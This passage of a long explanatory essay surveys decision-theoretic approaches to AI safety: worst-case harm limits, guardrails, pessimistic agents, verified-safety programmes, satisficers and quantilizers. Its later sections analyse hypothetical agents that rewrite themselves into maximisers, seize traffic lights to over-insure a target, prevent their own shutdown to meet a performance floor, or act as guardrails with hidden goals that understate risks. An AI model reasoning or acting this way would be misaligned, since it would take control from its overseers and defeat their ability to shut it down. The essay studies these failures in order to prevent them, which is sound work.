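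Even if the company can randomise, its choice among the other options still depends on whether Specialist is available. Without Specialist, it should mix Balanced and Fast. After the engineer adds Specialist, it should run Balanced with probability 25/32 and Specialist with probability 7/32. Adding Specialist does not make the company switch to Cautious, as it did without randomising, but it does make the company stop using Fast.

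The objection has little force against the second theorem. In the mouse experiments, the theoretical definition of regret compares the agent with every policy it could follow, so nobody can add an option by writing down another policy. The mouse also sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every level, without a conflict like the one between Balanced and Specialist. The objection applies more strongly to practical training methods, which compare the agent with its own best score so far or with a second agent, because their standard depends on which policies training happens to find.

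A company that chooses from a short list can handle the Specialist example by applying a fixed floor before calculating regret. Specialist scores 0 in normal traffic, so it fails a floor of 40, and once the designers remove it they choose Balanced again. But a new policy that passes the floor can still change which of the existing policies the company chooses. Adding one that scores 40, 40 and 72 would raise Balanced's largest regret to 30 and Cautious's to 27. The new policy's own largest regret would be 30, so the company would switch to Cautious.

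## The case for worst-case guarantees from cautious agents and safety checks

Adding a policy to the list can change every other policy's regret, but it does not change how likely any of them is to kill somebody. Supporters of worst-case guarantees therefore put the floor on harm. They define harm as an event $H$ that either happens or does not, and accept a policy only if the probability of harm stays within a limit $c$ in every model of the world that the evidence has not ruled out:

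$$P(H \mid \pi, e) \le c \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

This is a strict floor in which a policy's score is its probability of avoiding harm and $t$ is $1 - c$. Designers can then choose the most useful policy that stays within the limit.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning by analogy to a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the correct member. If it acts on the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher. But some theories fit the data much better than others, so the committee also needs a rule for deciding which members' predictions to consider.

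### One action and four models

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and its designers allow at most a 0.01 probability of harm. Four models of the world remain possible, each weighted by its probability given the data so far.

| Model | Weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.00225 |
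| D | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |

The average probability of harm is 0.00805, so a check based on the average allows the action. A more cautious check adds models, from most to least probable, until they cover 99 per cent of the weight, then uses the worst prediction among them. Models A and B cover only 95 per cent, so the check also includes C. The worst prediction is then 0.05, so the check rejects the action.

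More than half of the average comes from model D, whose weight the designers can hardly know. If that weight were 0.01 instead of 0.005, with the difference taken from A, the average would be about 0.0125 and the action would fail the test based on the average. The cautious check gives the same answer in both cases.

But the cautious check leaves out D, which gives a 0.9 probability of harm. With a cut-off above 99.5 per cent, the check would include D and its worst prediction would rise to 0.9. Leaving D out can even make the cautious check more permissive than one based on the average. If model C gave a probability of 0.004 and the limit were 0.005, the cautious check would allow the action, even though the average, about 0.006, would be over the limit.

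### Agents that plan for the worst case

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui applied worst-case reasoning to Markov decision processes. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent knows the probability of moving from one state to another only to within some tolerance. At each step it picks the action with the highest value if those probabilities turn out as badly as the tolerance allows:

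$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in U(s,a)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the set of probabilities within the tolerance, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a van scores 100 if it crosses a bridge and 0 if the bridge is closed, and the chance of closure is between 0.05 and 0.3. In the worst case the bridge averages 70, so a robust agent prefers a longer road that always scores 80.

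Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out a problem with using this method for safety. The agent must know every probability approximately, and can learn them only by visiting every state, including the disasters it is supposed to avoid. They also note an earlier experimental finding that agents do worse, on the whole, if they plan for the worst possible outcome.

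Their own agent starts with a list of models of the world and a prior over them. The list can be infinite, and a model's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy that its designers already trust. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight.
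2. It works out each policy's lowest expected reward among those models, and selects the policy for which this figure is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if that figure is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

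The mentor is necessary because a pessimistic agent avoids anything unfamiliar and would otherwise learn very little.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

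$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model. To find $c_E$, they alter the true model so that every reward becomes zero forever once $E$ happens. $c_E$ is the altered model's prior probability divided by the true model's.

The proof also relies on the altered model, which makes exactly the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, so no earlier data can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the altered model in its set, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or calls the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, whereas a list of forbidden outcomes protects only against the failures it includes.

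The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.1 and the altered model is a hundredth as probable, a 95 per cent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99995. At 0.999, the formula gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps, because the data raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, that the mentor's policy is on a similar list, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a computation within the models' time and memory limits can recognise $E$. The mentor can still cause $E$. A computer could run the agent only with very simple models, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

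### Models that describe only part of the world

A real agent is much smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete and correct model of it. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor) developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this problem and introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions. For example, "the traffic lights follow a fixed timetable" is compatible with many distributions that disagree about everything else. The agent judges a policy under each hypothesis by its lowest expected utility over the set, and then averages across hypotheses. In the simplest case, it maximises

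$$\sum_i w_i \min_{P \in K_i} \mathbb{E}_P\big[U(\pi)\big]$$

where $K_i$ is the set of distributions for hypothesis $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

In the bridge example, suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of 0.7, puts the chance of closure between 0.1 and 0.4, and another, with a weight of 0.3, puts it between 0 and 0.2. The bridge has a worst-case value of 60 under the first hypothesis and 80 under the second, so its overall value is 66. The agent would maximise ordinary expected utility if every set contained just one distribution, and would apply maximin if there were only one hypothesis, with a large set.

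This makes the assumption about truth much easier to meet. The agent needs only a hypothesis that is correct about the part of the world it describes, so it can use the timetable of the lights without modeling every driver. Models missing from the set are still a problem, because a hypothesis can be wrong even about that part.

The theory also addresses the complaint that cautious rules lead to inconsistent choices, as when the van company planned to run Fast if it drew the marked card and then could not. When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something, it keeps track of what its policy would have earned in the cases it has just ruled out, so it can follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Infra-Bayesianism is still mainly a mathematical theory. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers, which extends standard ideas about learning and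 regret to these sets.

### Checking each action before it happens

An agent does not have to be cautious if a separate check can block its dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues studied such a *guardrail* in a 2024 paper. No developer can test an AI system in every situation, but a guardrail only has to assess the action the agent is about to take.

Their simplest result applies when each observation is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. For a given action, the guardrail multiplies each model's weight by that model's predicted probability of harm, then uses the prediction of the model with the largest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that prediction. In the four-model example, the largest product is D's 0.0045, so the guardrail uses D's prediction of 0.9 and rejects the action. But the theorem does not specify how much data is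 enough, and an agent that learns as it acts rarely gets independent observations.

A second result drops the assumption of independence. The guardrail ranks the models by weight and counts a model only if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model above it. Let $I^{\alpha}$ be the set of models that count. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following holds at every step:

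$$P(H \mid \text{true model}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(H \mid i)$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, models A, B and C count and D does not. But if the true model had a prior probability of 0.1 and the designers wanted 95 per cent confidence, they would need an $\alpha$ below 0.005, which brings in D. The guarantee would then depend on D, which the 99 per cent cut-off excludes. The designers also have to guess the true model's prior probability, since they don't know which model is true.

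Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward rose above a certain level, the equipment exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned very little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. This result only weakly supports the worst-case method, because the simpler average did about as well in the range where the agent could still do something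 useful.

The experiment also shows that the total risk can be high even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail with access to the true model allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry that risk lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. With a limit of 0.01, the total risk over 25 actions could still reach 22 per cent. Designers who want a floor on the safety of a whole deployment therefore need a much stricter limit on each action.

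### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework for guarantees about whole AI systems. They argue that developers of highly capable AI should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They think testing alone cannot supply this evidence because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

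The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts.

For the van company, the world model might describe roads, vehicles and stopping distances. The specification might require the probability of hitting a pedestrian to stay below one in a million per trip, and the verifier would check whether the driving system meets that requirement under the world model.

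Pedestrians are hard to predict, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model should instead give a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This sets a strict floor without requiring designers to estimate how often pedestrians step into the road.

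Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no explicit model. Higher levels include learned simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that experts have fully audited, then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Engineers can mix levels, for instance using a stronger model for a van's sensors than for the people around it.

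Specifications also differ from the rewards that designers usually give AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it then has nothing left to optimise.

### Proofs that cover every input

Software is the easiest place to get such a guarantee, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and a description of the machine that runs it. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Formally verified software, such as the operating system core seL4, withstood the attacks. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, cites this in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) as evidence that the approach can work in principle. Ammann adds that proofs have been hard to scale up to large systems, but that AI tools could change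 this.

Suppose an AI model proves that the van company's program for reading delivery addresses cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes. The plausible set consists of these inputs, and the program has to pass on every one. There are more than $10^{2400}$ of them, too many to test, but the proof covers them all. It does not cover longer inputs or other kinds of failure.

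The company does not have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, carefully verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. But the company still has to trust the specification, since a program can be free of memory errors and return the wrong address.

### Both programmes in 2026

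Dalrymple set out to build the Guaranteed Safe AI framework at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The Safeguarded AI programme, which he designed, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its behaviour.

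The programme now has a narrower goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that there was little point in funding a team to train specialised ones. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, his successor as director, gave another reason in May 2026. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The technology is therefore advancing faster than its supporters expected, but their plan to make it a condition for deploying powerful AI has stalled.

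Yoshua Bengio continues the work on guardrails at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), he launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is designing a "Scientist AI", which estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. The system can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

A guardrail is useless if it has hidden goals and deliberately understates risks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce such a system. Their central theorem is

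$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how well each does on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most $RC$, or one in a million.

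Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem does not give a value for either quantity, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. The design is also incomplete, because the system has to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true" in its training data, and the paper gives requirements for doing this but no algorithm.

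The guardrail in this safety case uses the probability of harm averaged over theories, whereas the one in the 2024 paper searches for the most worrying plausible theory. The new guardrail compares this average with the probability of harm if the system does nothing. In the four-model example, it would start from 0.00805 instead of 0.05. If doing nothing had a 0.001 chance of causing harm, the action would raise the probability of harm about eightfold, and the guardrail would block it only if its threshold were lower than that. The safety case's estimates of danger also depend on what the data imply, so an honest predictor can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The safety case therefore supports a limit on average risk more directly than it supports a worst-case guarantee.

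### Whether caution ends in inaction

Critics can object that a sufficiently cautious system will do nothing. For almost any action, someone can construct a theory in which it leads to disaster, and under a worst-case rule one such theory can block the action. Bengio and colleagues put this problem first in their 2024 list of open questions, and note that some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions however much data the system collects. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has a similar drawback. Because it applies to any unprecedented event, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid new kinds of disaster may also avoid making discoveries.

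Cohen and Hutter's answer is to have the agent learn from a mentor. If the mentor drives a van over a new bridge safely, the agent has a precedent for doing the same. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, choosing heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They suggest that people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit them.

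This is a good answer for tasks that people can already do safely. It helps less with tasks beyond human ability, where matching the mentor may not be worth much and the mentor may not know which actions are safe.

LawZero's guardrail compares an action with doing nothing, which addresses a different part of the objection. Suppose a van has to drive through a storm to deliver urgent medicine. The drive has a 0.05 probability of causing serious harm, and leaving the patient without medicine has a 0.20 probability of doing so. A fixed limit of 0.01 rules out both options, while a relative limit allows the drive because it is safer than staying put. However, the designers must then estimate the harm from inaction, and that estimate also depends on their models.

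### Whether anyone can verify the real world

The other main objection is that the world is too complicated for a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. The guarantee then accounts for possible errors in the model, but it can be very weak. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only about 37 per cent confidence. To get 99 per cent, the designers would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

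Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system needs only one working plan to cause harm, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing because other people can challenge a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

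Engineers can also avoid verifying the most complicated part of a system. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the guarantee applies to the combination. The van company could let an unverified AI system drive while a small program monitors the distance to the nearest obstacle and brakes when it gets too short. The engineers would need to prove only that the monitor and brakes work for every road surface and speed in the plausible set, however the AI system drives.

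This works because engineers can define a collision in terms of distance and speed. Harmful advice is harder to define. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

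## Whether a threshold restrains a capable agent

A performance floor is appealing because an agent can satisfy it completely. If the floor is a score of 40 and a routing system can reach it with the vans it has, the system should have no reason to take over the traffic lights. Whether this works depends largely on how the agent chooses among the options that reach 40, which the floor does not specify.

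### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong challenged the idea that a threshold restrains a capable agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, a 90 per cent chance of making ten is enough.

Suppose this agent can rewrite its own code. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so

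$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer for } U \text{ exists}]$$

A satisficer that has a plan for reaching its target can also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan. This may be easier when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

The inequality shows that rewriting itself as a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer to do so. One reader asked why an agent that already meets its target would bother to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

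Another reader supplied an example in which rewriting is the only option that works. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected result is therefore

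$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$$

A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, and its expected result would be 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the show starts.

The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole policy in advance, she could plan to refuse the first offer and expect 9 without changing her code. Armstrong took this as further support, since such an agent already behaves like a maximiser. It does in this game, because 9 is the highest average available. But with a target of 8.5, both plans meet the target, and Sally can use any rule to choose between them. A modest target therefore allows an agent not to maximise, but does not ensure that its choice will be safe.

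A strict floor changes the kind of maximiser that the agent might become. An ordinary maximiser would run Fast, which fails a floor of 40 when the map is wrong. A maximin agent would meet the floor whenever any policy can, so a satisficer with a strict floor could hand control to one without putting its target at risk. The maximin agent would keep trying to raise its worst score even after it reached 40.

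Preventing an agent from editing its own code does not solve the problem, because the agent can still build a separate system to do the work. That system may continue after the agent has reached its target and stopped.

### Thresholds on averages and capped scores

Readers of Armstrong's essay disagreed partly because they had two different agents in mind. One accepts any option whose expected utility reaches the target. The other maximises a capped utility, so that every paperclip after the ninth is worth nothing. Their objectives look similar:

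$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,9\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(U,\,9)\big]$$

Suppose an option has a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected output is 10, so the agent with a threshold on expected output accepts it. The other agent counts at most 9 paperclips, so it values the option at only $9 \times 10^{-100}$ and prefers almost anything else.

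A capped Sally would also have no reason to rewrite herself before the game show. She would value 9 and 10 paperclips equally, so her expected utility would be 8.5 whichever prize she took. An uncapped maximiser could be a bad replacement for her, because it might give up a certain 9 paperclips for a tiny chance of a vast number. But she might still build one if that were the surest way to get 9 paperclips.

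| Objection | Threshold on expected utility | Capped utility |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts long shots | Applies | Does not apply |
| It may have to become an uncapped maximiser to reach its target | Applies | Does not apply in the game show |
| It does not determine a choice among acceptable options | Applies | Applies only to exact ties |
| It keeps gaining from extra certainty | Does not apply | Applies |

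Armstrong points out that the capped agent is already a maximiser. Its utility function has a ceiling, but it still looks for the option that brings it closest to that ceiling.

Armstrong thinks one possible fix for the first agent, requiring its expected utility never to fall below the target again, would backfire. Once the agent reached the target, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

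### Buying more certainty

An agent that receives 1 for passing a floor and 0 for failing has a capped utility. Suppose the routing system has a 99 per cent chance of scoring 40 today, and taking control of the city's traffic lights would raise that to 99.99 per cent. Its expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999, so if nothing else affects its utility, it should take over the lights.

This is *over-insurance*, in which an agent spends more and more resources on a target it will probably reach anyway. Armstrong's milder example is an agent that obsessively recounts the paperclips it has made. Each recount slightly reduces the chance that it has miscounted, and the agent gains nothing by stopping.

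The cap does make over-insurance easier to prevent. When the system already has a 99 per cent chance of passing, no further precaution can add more than 0.01 to its expected utility. If the designers subtract 0.02 for interfering with the lights, it will leave them alone. Deterring an uncapped maximiser that expected such interference to raise its score from 100 to 130 would take a penalty of more than 30. But specific penalties deter only the actions that designers think of. A general penalty for using money, energy and computing power covers more cases, though an agent may still find a harmful method that uses little of any of them.

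Other people's reactions can also restrain a satisficer. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. If the city has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the interference and impounding the vans, taking over the lights lowers the system's chance of passing to about 95 per cent. This protection is weakest against the most capable agents, which are the least likely to be caught. Interfering becomes worthwhile again once the chance of getting caught falls below about 1 per cent.

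Designers could also require a 99 per cent chance of passing and give no credit for a higher chance. The agent then gains nothing from the traffic lights, but it has no reason to avoid them either, because a plan with a 99.99 per cent chance also meets the requirement.

A floor over many environments can increase the demand for resources. Suppose the company needs 10 vans to reach its floor in normal traffic (probability 0.80), 14 in snow (0.15) and 30 during a fuel strike (0.05). The average requirement is about 12 vans, but a strict floor requires 30. Adding another environment can never reduce that number, as long as extra vans do no harm.

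The most worrying environment to add is one in which the company tries to switch the system off. If a shutdown at noon would stop deliveries and leave the day's score at 20, the system can meet a strict floor of 40 only by preventing the shutdown. Designers can avoid this by counting an authorised shutdown as a pass, but a system about to fail would then benefit from getting itself switched off.

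A larger plausible set can also restrain an agent. If the set includes a city that bans the company's vans after any interference with its traffic lights, a policy that takes over the lights falls below the performance floor there. Whether a larger set encourages or discourages the pursuit of power therefore depends on which environments the designers add.

### More outcomes on one side than the other

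Over-insurance is one route to a more general worry, *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Earlier theorems about this were about optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended them to agents that do not maximise.

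Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The table compares a maximiser with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser's choice | Satisficer's choice, with equal probability |
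|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Ghost | Ghost or cherry |
| 10, 0, 5 | Ghost | Ghost or apple |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Ghost or cherry |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Ghost or apple |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Cherry or apple |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is certain to survive in two and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

The proof works by swapping utilities. Whenever an agent favours the ghost, the designers can exchange the ghost's utility with the cherry's, or with the apple's, and the agent then favours a fruit. Each utility function that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent *retargetable* if changes of this kind redirect its choice. In general, let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes and $B$ a larger set that contains $n$ copies of it, and let $f(X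 \mid u)$ be the probability that an agent with utility function $u$ chooses an outcome in $X$. Then, among all the rearrangements $u'$ of any utility function,

$$\#\{u' : f(B \mid u') > f(A \mid u')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{u' : f(B \mid u') < f(A \mid u')\}$$

For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. The maximiser's counts are 4 and 2, and the satisficer's are 2 and 0, so both satisfy the inequality.

The result covers every rule whose choices depend only on expected utilities. A satisficer of this kind treats an acceptable outcome the same whether it is a cherry or a ghost, so when two outcomes swap utilities, they also swap their chances of selection. The same is true of a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options, if every option starts out equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer that picks from the top two outcomes behaves exactly like the satisficer in the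 table.

Staying on usually leaves more outcomes open than shutting down. Suppose an agent can reach 99 outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If 50 of the 100 outcomes, including shutdown, are acceptable, a satisficer that picks one of those 50 at random shuts down only 2 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that a threshold alone does not make an agent favour shutdown, but much weaker evidence that a satisficer is as dangerous as a maximiser. Averaged over the six rows, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for agents that minimise utility. Their theorem is about which side has more outcomes and does not measure how much harm an agent will do to reach one.

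Capability matters because an agent must be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game in which leaving the first room opens up many more possibilities. DQN, an early learning algorithm, cannot find its way out, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere cannot redirect it to them. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much further. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

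### What "most goals" means

In the theorem, "most" refers to the rearrangements of each utility function, not to the goals that designers would choose or training would produce. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and they list exceptions, such as an AI whose goals match human interests.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who co-wrote the defence of robust satisficing in *Tough enough?*, thinks the gap is larger than this suggests. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that these theorems, including Turner and Tadepalli's, do not establish what the argument for existential risk needs. An agent may value open options without pursuing them so strongly that it disempowers humanity, just as money would help most people achieve their goals but few would rob a bank to get it.

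Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) develops the criticism, aiming mainly at the 2021 theorem about optimal agents that Turner and Tadepalli generalised. Thorstad describes a "Dreamland" that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour entering it.

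Defenders of the theorem can accept the conclusion, in which case designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The counting floor had a similar weakness, because dividing "wrong map" into three environments changed which policy won.

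Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent's actual motives by rearranging its goals. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but this does not show that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more criminal rearrangements without making crime more likely. Designers of AI systems likewise do not assign utilities to outcomes at random, and a capable system may learn a good deal about morality in training.

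This is a strong objection to treating "most rearrangements" as a probability. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce decent goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real power and a strong incentive.

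Thorstad's argument also gives little support to the claim that thresholds are safe. The person in his example refrains from robbing the old lady because robbing her is worth −100, not because the person already has enough money. If Thorstad is right, how an agent values harmful outcomes matters most, and a floor adds protection only when those values are wrong.

### Quantilizers

A more promising way to restrain an agent is to change how it chooses among good options. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. The designers start with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted process, such as human decision making. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one from the top fraction $q$ at random, with probability proportional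 to its base probability.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this useful. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action below the cut-off has a probability of 0. An action above it has its base probability divided by $q$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than this. So for every action,

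$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now suppose each action has a cost $c(a)$, which is never negative and which the designers may not know how to measure. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If human dispatchers' plans cause an average of £2 of hidden damage a day, the quantilizer causes an average of at most £200 a day. It reaches that limit only if all the damage comes from plans in the top 1 per cent.

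This also addresses Armstrong's worry. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If one human plan in a billion builds a maximiser, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so with probability at most one in ten million. The theorem about retargetable agents does not cover this quantilizer either, because the theorem requires every option to start out equally likely. A base distribution in which people almost never seize the traffic lights keeps that action rare even if its utility is very high.

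A performance floor can give the same kind of guarantee. Suppose the company's system samples from the plans that human dispatchers might produce and uses the first that meets the floor. If 1 per cent of human plans meet it, this system is a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. If only one in a million does, the hidden harm can be up to a million times as high as with the dispatchers. So sampling from human plans restrains the agent when the floor is modest, but hardly at all when the floor is very demanding.

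Repeated use weakens the bound. If the agent quantilizes three decisions in a row with $q = 0.01$, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so such planning need not be much harder than ordinary optimisation.

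The guarantee also depends on what the designers failed to measure. Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The paper splits true performance into a measured score and an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part can only lower performance, and lowers it by at most $k$ on average in the human demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its measured score minus $k/q$.

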